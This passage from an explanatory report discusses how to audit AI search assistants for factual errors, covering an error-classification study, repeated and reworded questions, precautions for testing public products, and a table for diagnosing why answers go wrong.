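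Suzgun and colleagues classified all 1,497 errors in their main test. They attributed 38.8 per cent to a failure to find relevant material and 32.7 per cent to a source on the right subject but with different details, and concluded that the main problem was retrieval, not reasoning. These percentages are less certain than they look, because three language models assigned the labels and all three agreed on only 54.5 per cent of the errors. The researchers also acknowledge that the model writes the search queries and selects the sources, so it may still be the cause of a retrieval failure. Citations can't always show the cause of an error either, since Gemini's were redirect links that the researchers' software couldn't trace to a page.

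### Adding rewordings and repeat runs

Full Fact repeats its questions, NewsGuard originally worded each claim in three ways, and ISD asks in both English and Spanish. A better audit could combine repetition and rewording by asking every question twice in its original wording and twice in a reworded version, all on the same day. Testing five products with 100 questions would require 2,000 messages, fewer than the 2,400 in ISD's audit. Repeating the same wording would provide a baseline for how much answers vary without rewording.

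Tests of public products need extra precautions. Testers should send each message in a new conversation with memory and personalization switched off, from the same country, and in random order. People should write the rewordings. As in laboratory tests, the rewordings need to be checked for meaning, and each question with a false detail needs a counterpart with a true one.

Repeating the whole set of questions a week later would help to explain why answers change. If two replies on the same day disagree on 5 per cent of questions, and replies a week apart disagree on 12 per cent, the extra 7 percentage points probably reflect changes in the web or the product. Questions whose true answer changed during the week need a new answer key.

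To look for the causes of wrong answers, an auditor can save every cited page when the assistant replies. After a wrong answer, the auditor gives the same model a page containing the correct fact, using the company's API with search turned off, and asks the question again several times.

| Correct fact in the cited pages? | Usual reply when the auditor supplies it | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | Right | The search missed the fact, or the assistant had no access to the page |
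| Yes | Right | The assistant overlooked the fact among other material, or the error was a chance one |
| Yes or no | Wrong | The model misreads the page or trusts its own knowledge over it |

These causes are likely but not certain, because an assistant may read pages it doesn't cite, and the API version can differ from the one in the public app. Companies could remove much of this uncertainty by giving auditors the search queries, the retrieved text and the exact model version for each reply.
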